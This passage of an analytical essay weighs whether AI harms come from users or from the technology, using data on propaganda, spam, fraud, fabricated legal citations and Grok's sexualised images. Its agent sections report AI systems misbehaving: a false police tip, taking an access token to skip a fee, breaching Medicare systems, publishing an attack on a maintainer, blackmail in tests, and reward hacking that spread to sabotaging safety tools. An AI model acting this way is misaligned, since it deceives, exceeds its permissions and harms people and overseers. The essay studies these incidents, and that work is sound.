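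Daepp and colleagues dispute Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation for the shortage of political deepfakes. Campaigns could get around the distribution bottleneck by hiring influencers or paying content farms, which build large audiences for money. In their view, people held back because they feared prosecution or losing work, and because it is difficult to tell a lie that fits what the audience already knows. Indian fact-checkers noticed fewer voice clones from the company ElevenLabs after it began charging a dollar a month, a trivial fee whose payment reveals who the customer is.

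This also explains why scams and sexual fakes spread while political ones stayed fairly rare. A scammer is already breaking the law and has no reputation to protect. The evidence for this explanation is only moderately strong, because influencers and consultants have reasons to present themselves to researchers as careful and law-abiding, and the team interviewed no creators in Taiwan. Still, both explanations emphasize people and institutions more than the quality of the software.

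The interviews also revealed a use of AI that a list of fakes would miss. Indian campaigns pay people to post about a hashtag to make it trend. When they all pasted the same caption, fact-checkers could see that the posts were sponsored. Now ChatGPT writes a different caption for each poster. Copying text has been easy for decades, but AI can vary the wording so that the posts don't look copied. Each post may be true, or just an opinion, but together they give the false impression that many people thought of it independently.

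In Taiwan, a burst of such posts followed a mistranslated government alert that reported a missile when the object was a satellite. This case is difficult for the argument about demand, because people in an emergency want information before reliable sources have provided it. A larger supply of posts may matter a great deal for an hour or two, even if it matters little over a whole campaign.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

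Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 articles from DC Weekly, the Russian-backed propaganda site that Dolan described, which posed as an American news outlet. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied other outlets' articles almost word for word. From then on, it had one of OpenAI's models rewrite them. Some published articles still contained the model's notes about the slant it had been told to take, such as a cynical tone towards NATO.

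After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. Wack and colleagues used that period for comparison because output had dropped sharply in the last two months before the switch, so using those months would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The site had previously relied on a few outlets that already shared its slant, but with AI it could add the slant to an ordinary news report.

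The larger output didn't make the articles less convincing. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets persuaded readers, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible.

Of these counts, this one comes closest to measuring a marginal effect, but it measures output rather than harm. Pasting an article takes almost no time, so faster writing can't fully explain the increase. The operators also had AI score stories for importance, which may have helped them choose what to publish more quickly. They may also have hired more staff that month, and Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out other internal changes.

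Most of the articles were also routine news, published mainly to make the site look genuine. They made the invented stories it helped to spread more believable. There were more than a dozen of these, including one that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. A 2.4-fold rise in routine news doesn't mean that lies rose by the same amount. Attempts rose and persuasiveness per reader held steady, but the study didn't measure how many people read the site, so nobody can work out how much more harm it did.

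### What AI companies find among their users

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the people they ban, which are more recent than the election data. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, both probably in China. Members of one posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, which they posted with links to genuine news stories. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has a stake in that debate, but it acknowledges that the campaign exploited concerns the public already had.

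Anthropic also saw no evidence that material from a much larger operation, a platform aimed at voters in Malaysia, had spread into real communities. The platform had about a thousand fake accounts and links to an Istanbul company that sold access to it.

Four people who supplied Russian state media did reach an audience. One, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to write articles and also spread invented claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election. Another, who worked for a state outlet, used it to write captions and scripts for live television, some of which went on air. Anthropic judged that the four had produced output that would normally take a team of trained editorial staff.

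All these operations could produce text easily, but the clearest evidence of an audience comes from the one operation that already had channels. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution better than the 78 election cases do. It doesn't show how much harm AI added, since a state broadcaster would have filled the same airtime with something similar.

Anthropic tries to judge how much harm AI adds, which its section on cyberattacks calls "uplift". It bases this judgement on the speed, scale and depth of an operation, without a comparison group. It also says that the cases it describes are the most notable ones, not typical misuse, so they can't show how common any kind of misuse is.

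Counts of banned accounts don't solve this problem. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That number depends on how hard the company looked and on how many accounts each offender opened, which was 29 for the Bangladeshi operator alone.

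Each company also sees only its own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that offenders combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and that some use several companies' models for different parts of the work. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write 1,500 descriptions of images, probably to paste into another company's image generator. No company can monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. The offenders who try hardest to avoid detection are therefore the least likely to appear in these accounts.

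### Half of all spam

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda found that AI was writing 51% of spam by April 2025. They analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, calls the study the first academic work to quantify AI's role in spam and phishing.

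Nobody can know for certain whether a person or a machine wrote a given email. But people wrote almost all email before ChatGPT's release, so a detector that flags an older message as AI-written is almost certainly wrong. The researchers used emails from before the release to measure how often three detectors raised false alarms, and also tested the detectors on AI-written emails of their own. All three showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. The most precise detector gave the 51% figure, which the researchers consider conservative. The share was only about 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

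If 51% of spam is written with AI, the total volume of spam could be unchanged or could have doubled. If spammers who used to send 1,000 messages a day still send 1,000 but write 510 of them with AI, the volume hasn't changed. If they still write 1,000 by hand and send another 1,041 written with AI, it has roughly doubled. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the total number of messages before and after spammers began using AI. To measure harm, they need to know how many messages reached an inbox and led someone to lose money.

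TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* reports Barracuda's view that criminals use AI to refine their tactics, not to change them. They use it to polish their English and to write several versions of the same message, much as Indian campaigns vary their captions. In *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025), Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, says AI's share of spam is nothing to worry about as long as the spam remains text. That is reasonable for the emails in the sample, which Barracuda had caught, but the sample excludes the most important ones, which are any that AI helped get past the company's software.

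### What fraudsters use AI for

Company accounts of fraud describe a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that networks probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims. One group in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their social media posts about golf. The AI-written messages could be more engaging and "less obviously non-native" than those in traditional scams.

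Meeting strangers over a shared hobby is an old trick, which generative AI mostly amplifies. Its help with language does more than that, because it removes the clumsy English that used to warn some victims, though the accounts don't show how many people that warning saved.

### Fraud losses reported to the FBI

The United States has a long series of fraud figures because victims can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, it also reports AI-related complaints separately. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total.

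A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence, so the count depends on what victims mention and can be too high or too low. A complaint about a fake investment fund that advertised "AI trading" would be included even if a person wrote the whole pitch. The count would also miss fraud in which the victim received an AI-written email and never suspected that AI was involved.

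The second error is probably much larger. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, or about 0.5%. If 14% of those frauds had used AI-written text, as in Barracuda's sample, about 3,470 would have involved AI, some 25 times as many as the complaints mentioned. The comparison is rough, because Barracuda's emails are ones it detected, and the complaints mostly concern attacks that got through. But the FBI itself thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved.

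Estimates of AI's role in investment fraud depend heavily on what counts as involvement. Complaints that mentioned AI account for $632 million of investment losses. Cryptocurrency investment scams alone cost Americans $7.2 billion, and the FBI attributes most of them to forced-labour operations in Southeast Asia. Workers from similar operations told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT daily. If those workers are typical, AI had some part in several billion dollars of losses. Such operations were stealing money before they had ChatGPT, so neither figure measures how much harm AI added.

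AI-related complaints also involved larger losses, averaging about $40,000 compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Most of that gap arises because investment fraud, which tends to involve large losses, makes up a large part of the AI-related total. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $119,000 for all complaints. The remaining difference could mean that AI makes fraud more effective, or that the victims who lose most describe what happened in more detail.

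Voice cloning has attracted a lot of attention because fraudsters can use it to imitate a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025, less than 1% of all reported AI-related losses. This suggests that the most distinctive use of AI in fraud isn't yet the most expensive, though financial losses don't measure the distress of hearing a child's voice begging for help.

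### The trend since 2020

The AI category is too new to show a trend, but the total isn't.

| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of 2022, so losses grew faster in percentage terms before it than after. Anyone who attributes the $20.9 billion in losses to AI has to explain why growth slowed. But slower growth doesn't prove that AI added nothing, because losses might have grown even more slowly without it.

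In 2021 and 2022, losses rose by an average of about $3 billion a year. Had they kept rising by that amount, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025, $1.4 billion less than the actual total. Growth over the same two years averaged about 57% a year. At that rate, losses would have reached almost $40 billion in 2025, nearly $19 billion more than the actual total. Fraud therefore appears to have grown slightly faster than expected since ChatGPT's release under the first baseline but far more slowly under the second, and nothing in the series shows which baseline is right.

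Other things also changed in these years. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in 2025, more than half of all losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives the 2024 total as 859,532 complaints, so the number rose by 17% in a year, while the average loss rose by only about 7%. Fraudsters may be reaching more people, as one would expect if messages had become cheaper to send, or more victims may know where to report.

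Smaller categories are even harder to interpret, because with 26 types of crime to choose from, people can find support for either view of AI's effect. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, which looks like evidence that AI is increasing fraud. But extortion complaints from the same age group more than doubled in 2024 and then fell by more than a quarter in 2025, while AI kept improving.

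## Case reports: harm that nobody asked for

Unlike a fraudster who uses AI to deceive people, a lawyer who cites a court case that AI made up usually wanted a real one. The lawyer may be fined when the judge can't find the case. Deciding whether harm like this is a people problem or a technology problem requires knowing what the person wanted, what the system added, who could have prevented the harm, and whether it would have happened without AI. Reports of single cases are often the only source with enough detail to answer these questions.

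### Court cases that don't exist

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents may receive a name, court, year and quotation, all correctly formatted, for a case that no court decided. Damien Charlotin's database of such incidents listed 1,352 in April 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out false citations that no judge noticed or wrote about. It also depends partly on people sending in cases, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Some of the rise may therefore come from judges checking more often and readers reporting more. People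 also draft more filings with AI than before, so false citations could increase even if each user were as careful as ever.

Some lawyers use AI very carelessly. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one attorney's filings, and that he was fined and referred to the Bar. In September 2026, three Florida appeal judges criticised a family attorney for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). Weak arguments are harder to deal with than false citations, because a clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but somebody has to read an argument to know that it is bad.

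Invented cases harm people besides the lawyer who didn't check them. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that they waste the other side's time and money as well as the court's. They may also damage the reputations of the real judges whose names appear on the invented opinions.

Lawyers were already careless before 2022, so the amplification thesis explains why they didn't look the cases up, but it doesn't explain why the cases were invented. A lawyer who uses a chatbot can cite a nonexistent case just by being careless. In 2019, a careless lawyer might have cited an overturned ruling or copied a misleading quotation from an old brief. To cite a case that never existed, he would normally have had to make it up himself, and very few lawyers would risk their careers to do that.

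The lawyer could have stopped the fabricated citations most easily. In June 2026, Florida's highest court adopted rules that require lawyers, and people representing themselves, to certify that what they cite exists and is accurate (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). But developers can also reduce fabrications, for example by having the software retrieve real documents before it answers.

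Retrieval helps less than one might expect. In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17–33%. If each answer has a 17% chance of containing a hallucination and the errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has an 84% chance of getting at least one. A lawyer who has checked one good answer therefore can't assume that the next nine are good too, though newer tools may well do better.

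### A report for the Australian government

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte charged Australia's employment department about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, read the published review and found references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. He told the Associated Press that he noticed one false reference because it credited a colleague, a professor of public law, with a book he had never heard of on a subject outside her field.

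Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, in which it disclosed using an OpenAI model. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

If the recommendations didn't depend on the false sources, the direct harm was small, but the sources were there to persuade readers that somebody had done the reading. References, like tailored cover letters, used to be a credible sign of effort because they took time to produce. AI has made it easy to cite a relevant book without making it any easier to read one. A department that has caught one consultant with invented references has to check the references in the next report too, even if its authors read every source.

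The authors, Deloitte's own reviewers and the department all had a chance to find the errors, but it was an outsider with unusual knowledge who found them. A reader who didn't know the professor's work would have had no reason to doubt the book.

Consultants have always padded reports, and without AI the authors might have met the same deadline with a review that had thin or irrelevant references. AI amplified that padding, but it also added false evidence, which is harder to catch because readers can see that references are thin but not that a plausible title is made up.

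### The ship that wasn't carrying nuclear parts

The most dangerous error of this kind nearly caused a military confrontation. Earlier in 2026, US intelligence indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but never boarded it. The intelligence was wrong, and an analyst had prepared the report with the help of AI, according to a CNN story of 18 September that The Straits Times summarises in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and that officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation.

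CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Many outlets repeated CNN's story, but that doesn't make it more reliable. The account is credible enough to take seriously, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on Deloitte's report or the court filings, which anyone can read.

It is also the case where AI's contribution is hardest to establish, because intelligence services have made the same mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. An analyst working without AI in 2026 might also have misread the evidence, especially in wartime, when missing a real shipment seems worse than raising a false alarm.

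AI could have made the analysis sound more certain. An analyst who isn't sure what a list of industrial parts is for may write "possibly nuclear-related" and ask a specialist. A chatbot can produce a clear paragraph explaining what each part does in a weapon, and the officers who read the report then see a finished assessment instead of a guess. Whether this happened to the analyst is unknown, but the invented court cases and books were also false details that looked researched.

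### Why careful people stop checking

In all these cases, a person could have found the error before anyone relied on it, which is why writers such as Qin blame users. That blame is fair in the case of the lawyer with 46 hallucinations, but how carefully people check depends partly on the tool.

Suppose one tool gets 20% of its answers wrong, so its users learn to distrust it and check 90% of what it produces. If they catch every error they look for, 2% of all answers are wrong and slip through. A better tool gets only 2% wrong, and its users, who almost never find a mistake, come to check only 10%. Now 1.8% of answers are wrong and slip through. The tool has become ten times more accurate, yet almost as many errors reach the judge or the department. (The figures are invented, and people may check more than this when the stakes are high.)

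The users in this example skip checks because checking every answer from a tool that is right 98% of the time feels like a waste of time, and usually is, not because they have become lazier by nature. Relying on users' diligence is therefore likely to work worst with the best tools, unless the tools also show users which claims to check.

### A false tip about a murder

When an agent acts by itself, a person may have no chance to read what it writes before the text does harm. On 18 July 2026, for example, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

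Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed in October that a Claude model had sent police a false tip about a homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account at length. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect. It asked the police to get in touch, left the contact details blank, and submitted the form.

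Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't told it not to submit forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible, since the model had nothing to gain from a false tip.

Human decisions played even less part in the tip than in the unread sales report discussed earlier, which a manager at least decided to send. No person at Anthropic chose to contact the police, knew the victim's name or wanted anybody to believe that a witness had come forward. An employee asked to try out some web pages would hardly have claimed to have seen a murderer, although police receive false tips from attention-seekers and people with grudges. Without the agent, this tip would almost certainly not have existed.

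The false tip did very little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police objected to how long Anthropic took to detect and report it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in October. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those ten weeks looking for a nonexistent witness.

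Anthropic was in the best position to prevent this. It could have forbidden the model to submit any form, or let it practise on copies of web pages. It has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built software that blocked all the disclosed actions in the company's own tests. Blocking known cases is easier than blocking unexpected ones, but these tests show that Anthropic could have prevented the tip without changing anyone's character.

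### Getting the data without paying the fee

Anthropic classed most of the other actions in its disclosure as persistence, meaning that the model couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. The model took an access token, or digital key, from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database that normally charges a fee.

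The amplification thesis partly fits this case, because the researcher wanted the data. The case resembles the dial experiment by Köbis and colleagues, except that people who set the dial to profit had a good idea of what would follow. A researcher who asks for a statistical analysis hasn't made a choice about whether to pay. The model made that choice, and a human assistant who did the same would be held responsible for it.

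In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had reached both public and non-public files, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

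Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised, and that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by how long the company took to disclose the breach. Australia started an urgent review.

Human hackers often break into government systems, but security staff usually think about intruders in terms of motive. They protect payment systems and medical records most heavily because thieves want those, and hardly anyone would risk prison for unpublished health statistics. The risk of prison doesn't deter an AI agent that treats a locked page as one more obstacle. Systems that were safe because no criminal wanted them may now need protection too, like the people with $40 who were once not worth defrauding.

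### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The most personal harm came from an agent owned by a private individual. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026 he rejected a small change from an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun because the project had reserved the task for human beginners. The agent looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described these events in his own post, "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me".

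The agent's operator later contacted him anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied having ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared. The operator mostly sent the agent brief messages and let it work on its own. But the operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it believed it was right.

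This account is convenient for the operator, and nobody can fully verify it. Shambaugh thought the agent had probably written the attack without direction, but was not certain. If the operator did order it, this is a case of amplification, in which the agent helped an angry person write an attack faster.

If the operator was telling the truth, they wanted useful code and perhaps some entertainment, which makes the case harder to classify. The instruction not to stand down made a quarrel more likely, but it didn't mention Shambaugh. An operator who had submitted the same change by hand would probably have accepted the rejection, since the task was trivial. Programmers do insult maintainers who turn them down, but they have to be angry enough to spend an evening on it, whereas the agent could research a stranger's history and write a polished attack without anyone being angry.

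The operator could have prevented the attack by requiring approval for anything the agent published, which would have taken a minute per post. The operator is therefore to blame for recklessness, even if the attack came as a surprise. But as with fake intimate images, the person to blame is not the only cause. Anyone can write a personality file and run an agent, so there will be more such quarrels whatever the first operator has learned.

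Within days, the affair also led to a second harm to Shambaugh, this time through ordinary carelessness. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations from him that an AI tool had made up, and then retracted it. Of the two harms, only this one involved a reporter, who could have phoned him before publishing.

### Whose tendency is it?

A defender of the amplification thesis could also reply that models learn from human writing, which is full of lies, excuses, anonymous tips and furious blog posts. On this view, an agent that attacks a maintainer is imitating people who have done the same, so the tendency is human even if the operator didn't have it.

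This argument has some merit. The post about Shambaugh followed a familiar pattern of online complaint, and a model trained only on mathematics could not have written it. But a parrot that learned to swear from its owner may insult a guest whom the owner likes and didn't want to insult. Read strictly, the amplification thesis is about what people were willing to do, and nobody involved was willing to deceive the Philadelphia police.

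Models can learn from how people imagine machines, as well as from how people behave. In tests, Claude threatened people with blackmail, and Anthropic traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If Anthropic is right, the model picked up a role imagined for machines, which novelists and most of their readers don't act out themselves. The company says newer models no longer behave this way.

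The rewards that developers set in training matter as well. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a paper that Anthropic published in November 2025, about an experimental model trained on real coding tasks from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. The paper's title attributes this behaviour to reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by altering the test that checks a program instead of fixing the program. The spread from cheating to sabotage depends on how the training works. Knowing more about human dishonesty wouldn't have predicted it, because students who learn to cheat in mathematics don't usually go on to commit sabotage.

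The developers are people too, and haste or ambition led them to reward the wrong thing, which is a good reason to hold them responsible. But as with Robert Moses's overpasses, counting the designers among the "people" leaves no support for Ingram's advice to blame the user.

Some cases have both human and technical causes. The matplotlib agent's behavior probably resulted from its operator's provocative instructions, a style learned from human quarrels, and training that rewards finishing a task. No published evidence shows how much each contributed. An experimenter could measure the effect of the instruction not to stand down by running the same agent many times with and without it and counting the attacks.

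### How common such events are

None of these cases shows how often agents do harm that nobody asked for. The few figures that exist differ enormously.

After discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely. The search found four such incidents, or about one per 120 million records, and no others as severe, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%) when the UK AI Security Institute tested it.

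Both figures can be right, because they measure different situations. In most of the 481 million records, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything. In the British test, the Institute had asked the model to hack a simulated network, deliberately left the internet connected and used a version without the usual safeguards. The first figure is far too low for an agent with a browser and a difficult goal, while the second is far too high for someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. The rate for ordinary people's agents lies somewhere in the wide range between them.

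Even a company that keeps complete records can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 records and found three of the four incidents. Anthropic missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Someone who runs an agent at home may keep no records and never look for incidents. Companies also choose when to disclose them. Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a security test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to a report that Bot Mutiny cites.

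Charlotin's count has the same limitation. If judges notice and write about half of all cases with invented citations, the 2,184 listed cases imply about 4,400 in total. If they do so for only one in a hundred, the total is more than 218,000. Nobody knows which is closer. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of AI-assisted filings, which is uncertain too.

Severe and strange cases are also more likely to become known. Journalists have reason to cover an agent that libels a volunteer, but not one that accepts a rejection and moves on to the next project. To learn how often agents retaliate, researchers would have to follow a large sample of rejected changes, including the uneventful ones.

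## Before and after: what changed when tools, rules or fees were changed

A case report describes an incident with one version of a tool, so comparing harm before and after a change to the tool is often more informative. If harm falls while the users stay the same, the tool was part of the cause.

The main weakness of this test is that users may move to another tool. Suppose a website produces 1,000 abusive images a day, and a new filter cuts that to 100. If 600 of the missing 900 images turn up on other sites, the total falls by only 300 a day. Someone who counts images only on the filtered site will overstate the benefit, while someone who counts only on the other sites will see abuse rising and may think the filter achieved nothing.

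### Grok's edited photographs

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in January 2026 also owned the social network X. Users of X can reply to anyone's post and ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and the result appears publicly. During December 2025, more and more users asked it to undress real people, mostly women. They didn't need to get around any safeguard, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms.

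Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day. Those who estimated how many were sexual include the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, and Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher whose count Fortune (2026) describes.

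| Who counted | What they examined | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1–7 January, sorted by two AI models and partly checked by hand | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65%, or about 3 million over eleven days, were sexualised images of women, men or children |
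| AI Forensics | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh | Images posted over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |

The first two estimates differ partly because they count different things. The Center included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its sample was large, so the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. Its estimate of 23,000 images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

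The Center also didn't assess consent, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so its total may include pictures people requested of themselves. These were probably a minority, since AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else. Some readers may doubt the Center's neutrality because Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research, but the newspaper's separate and more cautious estimate is still very large.

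Grok could already edit photographs in December, so publicity probably explains much of the fourteenfold jump. But people who wanted such pictures could have made them before. Oh found that the five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes produced 79 images an hour, about one for every 85 from Grok. The comparison is rough, because images on specialised sites are likely to be more explicit. Still, most people who made these images with Grok probably would not otherwise have used one of those sites, let alone made the images in Photoshop.

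This counts against the strict reading of the amplification thesis, but the evidence would be stronger if somebody had counted people instead of images. CIR's *Grok'd*, which analysed requests made on 7 January, found that prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse.

### What the restrictions did

On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying users. The following week, X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

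Both the number of images and the share that were sexual fell. Conger and colleagues report that the paywall greatly reduced the number, but give no daily total for the period after it. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Verified users, who pay for their accounts, made 22% of the images before the paywall and practically all of them afterwards.

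The combined effect would be a fall of roughly 96% in images of people in minimal attire on Grok's public account, if verified users kept making as many images as before and nobody else subscribed. Before the restrictions, about 53 of every 100 images showed people in minimal attire. The paywall would leave 22 images for every 100 made before, and about two of those 22 would show people in minimal attire. The actual fall could be smaller, since some people may have subscribed in order to continue.

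Researchers at Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, found that the software itself was behaving differently. Even for paying users, it sometimes described a scene or made a toned-down picture instead of the one requested (CP24, 2026). The outcry and the official investigations might also have changed users' behaviour in the same weeks, but threatening users had achieved little. On 3 January, Musk warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Four days later, CIR collected about 1,600 requests for abusive images from a single hour.

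The restrictions covered Grok's public account but not its separate app and website. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot after X announced the second set of curbs. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, and for 29 of 43 in a later round, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests. These refusals suggest that the images resulted from xAI's choices rather than from an unavoidable feature of image generators.

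None of the counts covers private use, so some of the abuse may have moved from X to the app without being counted. The woman's followers don't see a private picture under her own post, which spares her one kind of humiliation, but its maker can still share it elsewhere. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) began investigating X over the images on 12 January. In September it warned platforms that they had only weeks left to put measures against intimate deepfakes in place, and in October it published an update on its Grok investigation.

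### Users who move elsewhere

An earlier crackdown offers more evidence on displacement. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for such material, shut down after losing a service provider.

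Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other websites for 48 weeks around these events. For each site, they estimated how much fake intimate material would have appeared if neither event had happened. This estimate, called a synthetic control, was based on activity in other kinds of pornography on the same site, which the crackdown should not have affected. The amount of fake material stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites, and the increases lasted.

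Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the crackdown moved the activity to other sites without suppressing it overall. The increases make displacement likely, but data from three sites can't show whether the total fell, because those sites may have gained less than was lost with MrDeepfakes. On one site, the rise also began before the vote. Improvements in AI image tools during 2025 might have made fakes increase faster than other pornography whatever Congress did. The researchers found no sign that the sites were removing material, so the study tests the effects of announcing a law and losing one website, not enforcement.

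Members of a forum for fake pornography are probably also more determined than people who join a craze on X. The research on opportunity and crime suggests that people with weaker motives are less likely to look for a substitute. Substitutes are easy to find, though. Marsh points out in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of AI-generated sexual images on X goes well beyond Grok.

### A fee that identifies the user

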